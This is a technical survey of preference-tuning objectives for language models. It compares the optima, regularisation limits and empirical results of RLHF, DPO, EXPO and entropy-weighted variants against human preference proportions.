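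To keep the text natural, Xiao and colleagues bring the reference back for responses it considers unlikely. They choose a threshold, written κ here, and use the entropy term where π_ref(y) is at least κ and the KL penalty with a weight of 1 elsewhere. The objective is the average of

r(y) − log π(y) + log w(y),

where w(y) is 1 for responses at or above the threshold and π_ref(y) for the rest. The same rewriting as before gives the optimum:

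π(y) ∝ w(y) π*(y).

For any threshold, the probability ratios among responses above it exactly match those required by human preferences. This is not guaranteed for responses below the threshold, or for how probability is divided between the two groups. The table applies the formula to three reference models, with π* fixed at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Reference | κ | Conditional optimum | Distance to π* | Distance with KL penalty, λ = 1 |
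|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.3 | (0.65, 0.33, 0.02) | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.13, 0.65, 0.22) | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.2 | (0.66, 0.33, 0.01) | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In the second row, people's favourite response falls below the threshold and gets 13% instead of 60%. The KL penalty gives it 29%. The variant therefore does worst when the reference model rarely gives a response that people like.

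The experiments used thresholds κ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A typical 200-token response has a probability far below all of them, so the code presumably compares κ with the probability of each token, not of the whole response. If so, w(y) is the product of the reference probabilities of the response's unlikely tokens, and two responses have the correct ratio only if their products are equal, as when neither contains an unlikely token.

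The variant does restore fluency. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with unscaled rewards.

| Setting | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy | Length × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.1 | 10.73 | 256 | 0.56 | 143 |
| κ = 0.3 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 | 201 |
| κ = 0.5 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.96 | 218 |
| KL penalty | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 | 113 |

With an entropy term in place of the KL penalty, OPT-1.3B's perplexity fell from 20.8 at κ = 0.1 to 6.8 at κ = 0.5, close to the 6.6 it had with the penalty. The entropy term also brought both models' pairwise probabilities closer to the reward model's.

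Surprisingly, the models trained with an entropy bonus had lower entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the variant concentrates on responses above the threshold. Another explanation is that the models may be writing longer answers with less variety at each step. This can increase the bonus, which depends on the whole response, while lowering the reported entropies, which are small enough to be averages per token. The last column, which multiplies the two reported averages, is higher for all three thresholds than for the KL penalty.

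Neither method meets an interpolation criterion. Plain preference-matching RLHF has one setting, whose optimum is π* on every prompt. It therefore corrects the policy on bad prompts and preserves it on good ones, but it has no λ that returns the policy to the reference. Changing the conditional variant's threshold κ doesn't do this either. A threshold of zero gives π*, and a threshold above every reference probability gives the optimum of the KL penalty at λ = 1. The conditional variant also changes the policy on good prompts, as the last row of the first table shows.

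### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

The KL penalty already contains an entropy term:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. RLHF gives both terms the same weight. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give them separate weights, a method they call Soft Preference Learning. It maximises

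Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − λ H(π, π_ref).

With the true scores as rewards, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/α) · π*(y)^(1/α).

Setting α equal to λ recovers RLHF, and setting α to 1 and λ to 0 gives preference-matching RLHF. The limits below hold when there are no ties.

| Weights | Limit of the optimum |
|---|---|
| λ → 0, α fixed | (π*)^(1/α), rescaled; this is π* if α = 1 |
| α → 0, λ fixed | The response with the highest r*(y) + λ log π_ref(y) |
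| α = λ → 0 | The mode policy |
| λ → ∞, α fixed | The reference's most likely response |
| α = λ → ∞ | π_ref |

When only α goes to 0, the one response that keeps any probability may not be the one people prefer. With the contradictory reference (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), that response is a if λ is below 0.63, b if λ is between 0.63 and 1.58, and c if λ is above 1.58.

Slocum and colleagues describe α = 1 as proportional representation, weighted by the reference as a prior. Suppose 70% of people prefer y₁, the reference gives it 10% of the time, and λ is 0.1. Ordinary RLHF gives y₁ 99.8% of the time, while α = 1 gives it 65% of the time. If the reference gives y₁ only once in a million, those figures fall to 0.5% and 37%. With α = 1, a small λ does not exaggerate the majority, and the reference's bias shrinks because its odds are raised to the power 0.1.

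However, α = 1 does not satisfy the strong criterion, because a high λ leads to the reference's most likely response instead of the reference itself. Setting α to 1 + λ solves this. The objective then equals, up to a constant,

−KL(π‖π*) − λ KL(π‖π_ref),

which is preference-matching RLHF with an ordinary KL penalty added. The exponents in the optimum, λ/(1 + λ) for the reference and 1/(1 + λ) for π*, add up to one. The policy is therefore the average of log-odds described alongside EXPO, which meets both the strong criterion and the preservation criterion. Slocum and colleagues don't single out this rule, but the highest entropy weight in their experiments, α = 1.1 with λ = 0.1, happens to satisfy it.

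#### Training on pairs

Solving the optimum for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives a loss for labelled pairs:

−log σ( α log [π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − λ log [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

With α = 1 + λ, this is the same log-odds averaging loss, with λ on a different scale. On pairs with a single label, a larger α makes the model much less extreme after a short training run. For example, if the reference model gives both responses equal probability, λ = 0.1 and α = 1.1, the loss on a pair falls to 0.1 when the winner is 7.7 times as likely as the loser, compared with 6 billion times for DPO.

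For a fixed λ, the optimum is DPO's optimum raised to the power λ/α and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues therefore call α/λ a global temperature. Ordinary sampling temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, which can change the order of whole responses. Suppose a model starts with token A 40% of the time, and the rest of the response is then certain. Otherwise it starts with token B and continues in one of two ways, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The most likely response starts with B and has a probability of 42%. An ordinary temperature of 2 lowers that to 33% and raises the probability of the A response to 45%. A global temperature of 2 gives the B response 38% and the A response 37%, which preserves their order.

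Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on Anthropic's preference data with λ = 0.1 and measured the quality and variety of its output in three ways each. Their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine combinations, and beat every other sampling method they tried in six. Quality eventually declined as α rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense, even at a global temperature of 11. On difficult grade-school mathematics problems, a second Mistral model solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts. DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

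Going by the exact optimum, we would expect much worse text at high temperatures. If each of 10⁴⁷ gibberish strings has a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, together they account for only 10⁻¹³ of the reference's output. Raising the reference to the power 1/11 gives them a combined weight of more than 10⁴¹, while no sensible response can have a reference weight above 1. The difference probably comes from the data. The paired loss covers only responses in the dataset, so it never pushes probability towards gibberish, whereas the reinforcement learning used by Xiao and colleagues samples from the policy itself. Çağatan and Akgün, who derive SimPO from maximum entropy reinforcement learning by adding SimPO's length correction and margin, similarly attribute its success partly to its fixed dataset.

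#### Lowering the entropy instead

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, had already proposed the same paired loss, mainly to make the policy more concentrated. Writing s for α/λ, their optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/s) exp(r(y)/(sλ)).

On another Mistral-based model, an s of 0.9 or 0.95 raised the average score above DPO's on all four benchmarks. Coding accuracy, for example, rose from 28.8% to 30.7% at 0.95. Some of the gains were no larger than the variation across three training runs. An s of 1.1 helped only when the model had more than 100 attempts at each coding problem.

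Concentrating the policy can be sensible for benchmarks with correct answers, but it moves the optimum away from the preference probabilities and changes the limit at high regularisation. If s stays at 0.8 while λ grows, the policy approaches the normalised π_ref^(1.25), which turns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) into about (0.41, 0.41, 0.17). The optimum approaches the reference only if α/λ tends to 1, as it does when α = 1 + λ.

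### Softening the target and keeping the KL penalty

*Soft Preference Optimization* leaves the KL penalty whole and puts α in the preference term, whose minimum is π*(y)^(1/α), rescaled. The paper's theorems cover only that term, but the behaviour of the full loss follows from its slope. With two responses, let p be the share of people who prefer y₁, t the policy's probability of y₁, and L and L_ref the log-odds of y₁ under the policy and the reference. At the optimum,

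σ(αL) − p + λ t(1 − t)(L − L_ref) = 0.

This equation has no simple solution for t, but its limits are clear. As λ approaches 0, αL approaches the human log-odds, so the policy approaches π* if α = 1. As λ grows, L approaches L_ref. The full loss with α = 1 therefore has both limits that the strong criterion requires, and it preserves good prompts for the same reason that EXPO's compositional loss does.

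If α goes to zero instead, the policy approaches the mode policy no matter how large λ is. The KL penalty for always giving response a is at most log [1/π_ref(a)], which is 0.92 in the shared example, while the advantage that the preference term gives a sufficiently concentrated policy grows in proportion to 1/α.

The full loss also keeps gibberish unlikely. The preference term doesn't depend on the probability of a response that nobody compared, so only the KL penalty determines that probability. At the optimum, it is π_ref(y) e^D, where D is the policy's total KL divergence from the reference. If D is 0.1, gibberish is about 10% more likely than under the reference, and its probability stays negligible. This holds at every positive λ, even as the compared responses approach their correct ratios.

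Training has to estimate the KL penalty from the policy's own output, which is slow to generate with a language model. *Soft Preference Optimization* saves time by generating a batch of responses only occasionally and reusing it between updates. It also sums the divergence over each token's full distribution, which makes the estimate biased but less noisy.

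## Running the test on language models

Hu and colleagues chose the preference probabilities in the three-response example themselves, so they knew which policy each loss should reach. With a language model, those probabilities have to come from repeated human judgements. The responses are also long strings with very small probabilities, and training stops well before the optimum.

### How many judgements it takes

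Telling a 60/40 split from a 70/30 split on a single pair takes a surprising number of raters. With n labels, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.49/√n in the first case and 0.46/√n in the second. For a cut-off between them to be wrong no more than 5% of the time on either side, n must be about

[1.645 × (0.490 + 0.458)/0.10]² ≈ 243.

Accepting a 20% chance of missing a true 70/30 split lowers this to about 140. With ten raters, classifying a pair as 70/30 when seven or more votes favor the preferred response mislabels 38% of the 60/40 pairs and 35% of the 70/30 pairs.

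Scoring a policy over many pairs is much cheaper. Let t be the policy's probability of y₁ as a share of its total for the pair, let p be the true share of people who prefer y₁, and let z be 1 if a rater picks y₁ and 0 otherwise. Averaged over raters,

(t − z)² = (t − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so if a developer scores models trained at two values of λ on the same held-out labels, the difference between their scores estimates the difference in their squared errors, even with one label per pair. In the shared example, about 260 single labels spread over the three pairs would separate π* from the reference by three standard errors.

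Measuring the error requires an estimate of p(1 − p), though finding which λ has less error does not. Since p(1 − p) is half the rate at which two independent raters disagree, two labels per pair are enough if there are many pairs.

Some datasets have more than two judgments per comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. More than 2,582 of its prompt-response sets have judgments from at least ten people each. AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference tuning, also has rater shares in its validation set, and Chen and colleagues used them to compute their idealised optima.

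When a dataset doesn't record what share of people preferred each response, some researchers use a model's ratings instead. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) treat GPT-4's scores as a reasonable approximation to human preferences in *DPL*, and note that about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback received equal scores. But the gap between two scores shows how much better one judge considers a response, and that gap might be small even when 90% of people prefer the same response.

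The test also needs pairs of responses that reflect different values. A λ-sweep on near-identical responses would reveal little, because people would split roughly evenly on most pairs, and a policy could match those splits without having learned anything about people's values. Zhang and colleagues found that four responses sampled from a model in the usual way to an everyday prompt seldom covered the values people disagree about. Averaged over models, only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values. When they asked one model to write four responses with diverse values, 60% of the sets did.

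### Long responses and unfinished training

The ratio between two responses' probabilities often reflects their token counts more than their content. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes much of this effect. It also changes what the test measures because, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalised probabilities. A model could match people's preferences on that measure and still produce answers in proportions quite different from those preferences.

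Small errors also add up over a long response. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by *collision probability*, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical or, in a looser version, their expected similarity. They prove that a model's collision probability differs from its target's by at most the square root of KL(target‖model). For a response of L tokens, that divergence is L times the average divergence per token. Using this bound to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 requires an average divergence per token of at most 0.01 for a one-token response, but at most 0.00005 for a 200-token response.

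Two designs avoid the problem. The first asks multiple-choice questions, so the response is a single token. The second asks open questions, and a judge sorts sampled responses into categories and counts them. The second design's results depend on how good the categories are, and with 100 samples, the standard error is about five percentage points when responses split evenly between two categories.

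Unfinished training is harder to control for. λ affects both DPO's optimum and how quickly training approaches it, so a sweep over λ with a fixed training schedule would mix the two effects. Each value of λ needs its own check that more training no longer changes the result. Each pair also needs enough raters that DPO has a finite optimum.

### Preference-matching divergence

Xiao and colleagues devised a measure that comes close to the one the criteria require. For each test prompt, they generate two responses and compare the model's relative probability of the first, t, with the probability q that the reward model implies. The *preference-matching divergence* is the average over prompts of

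t log(t/q) + (1 − t) log[(1 − t)/(1 − q)].

It is zero when the two agree on every pair. They applied it to ordinary RLHF and to their conditional entropy method, with three settings of its threshold κ.

| Model and λ | KL penalty | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | 2.23 | 1.71 | 1.57 | 1.62 |
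| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| OPT-1.3B, 1 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The conditional method has the lower divergence in all 18 comparisons. The abstract reports improvements of 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. The Llama result is at λ = 1 and the OPT result is at λ = 0.1. OPT's best improvement at λ = 1 is 24%, from 1.17 to 0.89, and Llama's best improvement at λ = 0.1 is 13%.

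The target in the table is the learned reward divided by λ, so it changes with λ rather than staying fixed across the sweep. At λ = 0.1, the target greatly exaggerates the reward model's original majorities.

All the values are also large. If the reward model's probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a policy that split every pair 50/50 would score 0.31, and one that put all its probability on a randomly picked response would score 1. These benchmarks are rough because the real probabilities are not spread exactly evenly, but a policy would score 1.57 if it always gave responses that the reward model favoured only 21% of the time. Even the better method leaves the models far from their target, and length is a likely reason.

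Length may also explain part of the improvement. At λ = 1, Llama's responses were more than twice as long with the conditional method as with the KL penalty, and averages of up to 256 tokens suggest that many were cut off at a length limit. Two responses cut off at the same point have equal token counts, which makes their probabilities less lopsided regardless of content. This would have improved the conditional method's results if Xiao and colleagues scored each model on its own responses, which the definition doesn't specify.

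The biggest limitation is that the test compares the policies with a reward model instead of with people. Both policies were trained with that same reward model, so a low divergence shows that training followed its objective, but not that the reward model captured human preferences accurately. The reward model learned from Anthropic's data, which has one label per pair. Applying the squared-error score above to that dataset's 12,500 held-out comparisons could have provided a check against human judgments.

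### EXPO on language models

Hu and colleagues tested EXPO on real preference data with Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. On Anthropic's dataset, they fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses for two passes, then trained a copy with each loss for one pass. GPT-4o compared the copies' responses with the dataset's preferred responses. Both EXPO losses had a higher win rate than DPO and IPO on Anthropic's data and on IMDb, a set of film reviews. On Anthropic's data, they also beat SimPO and KTO.

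They then sampled 25 responses to each prompt in Anthropic's test set to measure variety. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, so a lower score means more variety. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 are the proportions of different words and word pairs.

| Measure | DPO | EXPO, compositional | EXPO, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
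| Distinct-1 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

EXPO's outputs are more varied on every measure, which fits the theory. But the differences are small, and the table has no figures for people or for the reference model. Without them, we can't tell whether the extra variety puts EXPO closer to the target or further past it.

A larger test used Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions in which GPT-4 Turbo writes the opposing answers and judges each pair. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

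| Training | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.33 | 4.04 |
| IPO | 11.16 | 13.31 |
| DPO | 14.62 | 16.71 |
| EXPO, regression | 14.64 | 20.32 |

EXPO and DPO have nearly equal raw win rates, so EXPO's whole advantage comes from the length correction. With 805 questions, a raw win rate near 15% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a lead of 3.6 points is encouraging but not overwhelming.

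#### Why a win rate does not test interpolation

These results suggest that EXPO is a good way to train a model, but they are not evidence that it reaches π*, because the policy with the highest win rate is usually not π*. A policy's expected win rate is Σ π(y) g(y), the reward term in IPO. Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes this term always gives the response with the highest g. The table shows this for the shared example, with the reference as the opponent. The error is the average squared difference between the policy's pair probabilities and people's.

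| Policy | Win rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 0.024 |
| π* | 55.4% | 0 |
| DPO, λ = 1 | 56.9% | 0.005 |
| DPO, λ = 0.1 | 63.8% | 0.064 |

The policy with the largest error has the highest win rate. A policy trained with a loss that perfectly met the strong criterion would have a lower win rate than DPO at λ = 0.1, so when EXPO wins on a benchmark, the win must come from something other than an exact match with people's preferences. Very different policies can also have the same win rate. For example, the policy (0.78, 0, 0.22) never gives the second-best response but has the same win rate as π*.

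Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues report that raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 in the regression loss made no substantial difference to performance on Anthropic's data. For a pair that was labeled once and whose responses are equally likely under the reference model, that change lowers the winner's optimal probability from 90% to 75%. Either training stopped too early for the optimum to matter, or the win rate is barely sensitive to a change of that size.

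The sampling settings also hide differences. For the win rates on Anthropic's data, the model chose each token from only the most likely tokens needed to reach 80% of the probability. If one token has 85% and another has 15%, the second never appears.

Chen and colleagues compared win rate with how often a model ranks the preferred response first. The two rose together early in training but moved in opposite directions once the model was far from the reference. Win rate therefore can't reliably show whether a model ranks responses correctly, let alone whether its proportions are right.

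### Tuned models compared with people

Measurements of variety need a human baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. The original study collected no human answers. It compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, but any two answers to the same question are more alike than answers to unrelated ones. The re-examination leaves open whether models' answers are unusually uniform.

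Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 participants from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the team had selected to differ in the values they expressed. The team also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers.

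People's choices covered the full range from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. The models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of the human scores. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably widen their range.

Some of the spread in human scores is probably due to chance. If the two dimensions have equal numbers of prompts, each person's score on a dimension is the average of about seven choices, and scores would vary by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 even if everyone had identical tastes. Chance does not explain why all the models lean the same way. The survey also does not show what caused the lean, because it compares finished models rather than the same model before and after preference tuning.

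Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with respondents to three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They gave each model a question, its answer options and a description of a demographic group, then compared the model's probabilities with the group's answers. Three of the four models had probabilities that were too concentrated. Two answers from the same model matched each other more often than answers from two people in the group, with a median ratio of 1.6 to 2.9 depending on the survey. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, had a ratio close to 1.

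The ratio can be 1 even when the answers differ, since a 70/30 split and a 30/70 split have the same collision probability. Before fine-tuning, the median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.32 for every model, including Qwen3.5-2B, on every survey.

They then fine-tuned the models on people's actual answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. With the full data, the median total variation distance fell to between 0.06 and 0.11. Smaller datasets could make the results worse. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from about 1 to 2.2 before it recovered. Language models can therefore reproduce human proportions quite closely when matching those proportions minimizes the training loss. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how DPO or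 any other preference loss would do.

### Estimation error and objective error

In an appendix, Skobelev and colleagues separate two reasons why a preference-tuned model's variety might differ from people's. Write C for collision probability, π̂ for the trained policy, π_λ for the exact optimum and p for the human distribution of responses. Averaged over training runs,

C(π̂) − C(p) = [C(π̂) − C(π_λ)] + [C(π_λ) − C(p)].

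The first bracket contains the errors from finite data, limited model capacity and early stopping. It can vanish with enough data, a flexible model and complete training. The second bracket contains the error built into the objective, which more data cannot remove. This decomposition holds by definition, and Skobelev and colleagues did not measure either part for a preference loss.

In the shared example, the second part can be calculated exactly. The collision probability of π* is 0.46. At DPO's optimum it is 0.38 when λ is 5, 0.50 when λ is 1 and about 1.00 when λ is 0.1, so the error built into the objective is −0.08, 0.04 and 0.54. A run at λ = 0.1 that starts at the reference's collision probability of 0.36 and ends near 1.00 must pass through 0.46. If it stopped there, the two errors would cancel and the model would appear to have the right amount of variety, but further training would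 reduce that variety too far.

Repeating the training at the same λ with more data and more steps can separate the two parts, at least roughly, which measuring a single finished model cannot. Any gap that remains once the result stops changing comes from the objective or the model's limited capacity. Skobelev and colleagues trained on 18 or 20 different amounts of data per survey, and a preference loss would need a similar series of runs at every λ. The comparison should also use the full distribution, because two distributions can have the same collision probability even when they favor different answers.

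### Sweeps of λ so far

Nobody appears to have published a full λ-sweep that scores a language model against human preference probabilities, and the existing sweeps measure other things.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tried DPO at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 2 and 5, using pairs that the model had judged itself, and measured the share of problems solved on the first attempt. That share was 5.06% at the usual λ of 0.1 and 13.56% at λ = 5, the best run, which was still below supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that many of the preference labels were close to arbitrary. This is consistent with the results, because DPO treats each single label as a unanimous preference, and in a short run only a high λ keeps the policy from fitting them closely.

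*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) tuned a Mistral model on nursing notes at λ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and measured perplexities of 14.2, 14.0 and 14.1. Each had a reported spread of almost 3, so the results give little support for the paper's preference for λ = 0.05.

Slocum and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 and varied the entropy weight. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, they checked whether the model's probabilities matched how often its answers were correct. Compared with the model before preference tuning, DPO made this match worse, and a higher entropy weight made it better. The method would suit human preferences well because each answer is a single token, but the target here was the correct answer rather than the share of people who would choose each answer.

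Chen and colleagues came closest to running this test, but they varied λ only in the idealised optima, not in the trained models. They also recorded only which response was more likely, so a model that gave the preferred response 51% of the time scored the same as one that gave it 99% of the time.

Survey data would make a proper sweep fairly easy. For any two answer options, the preference probability is the first option's share of the respondents who chose either one. If 300 people chose the first and 100 the second, it is 0.75. The probabilities for all pairs then fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and π* is the survey's distribution of answers. The responses are one token long, and some questions have thousands of respondents. The sweep would show whether a real network, with parameters shared across thousands of questions, approaches π* as λ falls or moves past it towards a single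 answer. It would not settle how a loss behaves on ordinary conversations, because the survey records preferences between positions on a question, not judgements of long replies.

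## Whether a model should reproduce the spread of preferences

As regularisation vanishes, a policy should approach π* under the strong criterion and the mode policy under the weak one. Both endpoints give bad answers on some prompts, and π* has the further problem of depending on how many ways an answer can be worded.

### The case for proportions

Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the decision might depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. This example is a weak argument against the mode policy, because the majority changes sides and so the policy's answer would change too. Comparing 90 to 10 with 60 to 40 would be a stronger example, since the mode policy gives the same answer in both cases.

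Even so, the chain learns very little from one answer drawn from π*. It would have to ask about 20 times to distinguish a 90/10 split from a 60/40 split with a 5% chance of error either way. A model that stated the percentages would be more useful. Proportions matter more when many people ask the same question. If 51% of people prefer coffee and a million people ask for a drink, the mode policy recommends coffee to all of them.

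Hu and colleagues describe three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. People like *a* and *b* almost equally, very slightly preferring *a*, and strongly dislike *c*. The mode policy never gives *b*. If 51% prefer *a* to *b* and 99% prefer *a* to *c*, π* gives *a* 50.7% of the time, *b* 48.7% and *c* 0.5%. The example is a good argument for variety among good answers, but not for exact proportions, because a policy that split evenly between *a* and *b* and never gave *c* would provide that variety just as well.

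In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that proportional policies are also harder to manipulate. In one of their examples, 30% of people rank three responses a, b, c, 45% rank them b, a, c, and 25% rank them c, a, b. RLHF without a penalty always gives a, which has the highest Borda count. If the 45% falsely rank a last, it always gives b instead. The same lie has much less effect on the Bradley–Terry policy that best fits the reported rankings. When all pairs are compared equally often, b's probability rises only from about 40% to 43%.

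### The case for the mode

Rafailov and colleagues write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe but, when asked about it, should not assert it half the time. Similarly, a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes, but its own code should resemble the best code in its training data, even if such code is rare.

These remarks are about imitating training text and apply only partly to π*. The share of people who believe a claim may differ from the share of raters who prefer a response asserting it, since raters can look the answer up. But π* also reproduces the mistakes that raters still make. Suppose a coding prompt has one good program and nine equally flawed ones, and raters prefer the good program to any flawed one 95% of the time. π* then gives flawed code 32% of the time, because the small probabilities of the nine flawed programs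 add up, while the mode policy always gives the good program.

However, the mode policy is only as reliable as the majority of raters. If 55% of raters hold the misconception and judge by it, the mode policy asserts it every time, while π* asserts it 55% of the time. If exactly half hold it, the two responses tie, so DPO would not correct the misconception in the case Rafailov and colleagues describe unless the raters were better informed than the public.

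Disagreement can also come from inconsistency within each person. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) applies the Bradley–Terry model to individual raters, who may answer the same question differently on different occasions, especially when they see little difference between the responses. A 70/30 split between coffee and tea could mean that 30% of people prefer tea, or that everyone slightly prefers coffee but picks tea 30% of the time. In the second case, a model that chooses tea 30% of the time isn't representing a minority, because everyone prefers coffee.

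Xiao and colleagues' target covers only questions of opinion or taste, so it excludes the factual cases. They also want to exempt prompts on which the reward model may generalise badly. The restriction is sensible, but a developer cannot enforce it with comparison labels alone. A 70/30 split over drinks produces the same data as a 70/30 split over a disputed fact, so any loss computed only from the labels will treat them alike. The developer would need to mark the prompts separately and then, for example, lower the exponent α of *Soft Preference Optimization* towards zero on factual ones.

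Hu and colleagues say that whether to prioritize the strong criterion "may depend on the application scenario", and they accept that always giving the top response may sometimes be desirable. A single assistant gets some questions that call for the top response and others that call for a spread of responses, so the choice has to be made for each prompt.

### One answer in several wordings

Suppose response a in the shared example comes in two wordings that people like equally. Each keeps a's score, so the four responses have weights of 6, 6, 3 and 1. The total share of a under π* rises from 0.6 to 0.75, although nobody's preferences have changed. Extra wordings of b would raise b's share in the same way.

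| Wordings of a | Wordings of b | Total share of a | Total share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 1 | 2 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 1 | 10 | 16% | 81% | 3% |

In every row, the policy exactly matches the preference probability for every pair of responses. Yet in the last row it gives b five times as often as a, even though people prefer a to b by two to one. Real answers have far more than ten wordings, and longer answers have more than short ones. A policy that matched π* would therefore favour the answers with the most wordings, because the probabilities of those wordings add up, which is also how gibberish can take over.

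The mode policy always gives some wording of a, as long as a keeps the highest score. RLHF and DPO also avoid the problem at every λ if the reference model splits its original probability for a between the two wordings. In that case, the number of wordings doesn't matter because of the reference model's influence, which the strong criterion is meant to remove.

Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and a rule is independent of clones if adding one does not change the result. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method of fitting a reward model lacks a version of this property. When raters have different tastes, adding copies of one response changes the average win rates of the others, which determine their fitted scores. They demonstrate this with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of rater who cared to different degrees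 about food, art and romance. The topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art after they added near-copies of some descriptions to the original dataset.

Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so a near-copy mostly shares the weight of the original. In one illustration, a response has a weight of 0.375 on its own and a combined weight of 0.42 with its copy. On the Paris data, the rewards for the three topics barely changed when the copies were added. The experiment uses only one prompt, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how common clones are in practice.

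Stable scores do not fix the shares under π*, though, because two wordings with the same score still get a full share each. The target itself would have to change to

π(y) ∝ w(y) exp r*(y),

where w(y) is the response's weight. If each wording of a counts half, the weights are 3, 3, 3 and 1, and a is back at 0.60. DPO at λ = 1 has this optimum if w replaces the reference policy. Someone still has to decide which responses count as the same answer, such as whether a suggestion of espresso is a suggestion of coffee.

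### When π* equals first-choice shares

If choices obey Luce's choice axiom, π* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) means that 60% of people would choose a from all three responses. Under this axiom, which R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The two-to-one odds of a over b therefore also hold when c is available, and the first-choice shares are exactly π*. Xiao and colleagues assume the axiom by using the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks a first choice with probability proportional to exp r*(y), then picks a second from the remaining responses by the same rule, and so on.

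Duplicate wordings break the axiom. If 60% of people want a and don't care how the model phrases it, offering two wordings of a splits their first choices into 30% for each, with 30% for b and 10% for the remaining option. Each wording is now chosen as often as b, but would still beat b by two to one if it and b were the only options.

It can also fail when people differ, even if it holds for each person. For example, one of two equal-sized groups might have a preference-matching policy of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Overall, the first-choice shares are (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). The pooled comparisons happen to fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but they give a π* of about (0.41, 0.18, 0.41). This π* assigns 18% to the second response, although it is the first choice of only 10% in each group.

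Pairwise data are not enough to detect such a discrepancy. The three preference probabilities in the shared example are compatible with any first-choice share between 52% and 67% for a, between 19% and 33% for b, and between 0% and 14% for c. For instance, 41.7% of people might rank the responses a > b > c, 25% a > c > b, 19% b > a > c, and 14.3% b > c > a. These rankings match all three preference probabilities, and nobody's first choice is c, but π* still produces c 10% of the time.

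Kim and colleagues use two populations to prove that pairwise preferences do not determine first-choice shares. In the first, equal thirds rank the responses a > b > c, b > a > c, and c > a > b. In the second, two thirds rank them a > b > c and one third c > b > a. Both populations prefer a to b, a to c, and b to c by two to one, but their first-choice shares are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 0, 1/3). A λ-sweep on survey data avoids this problem because it starts from first choices.

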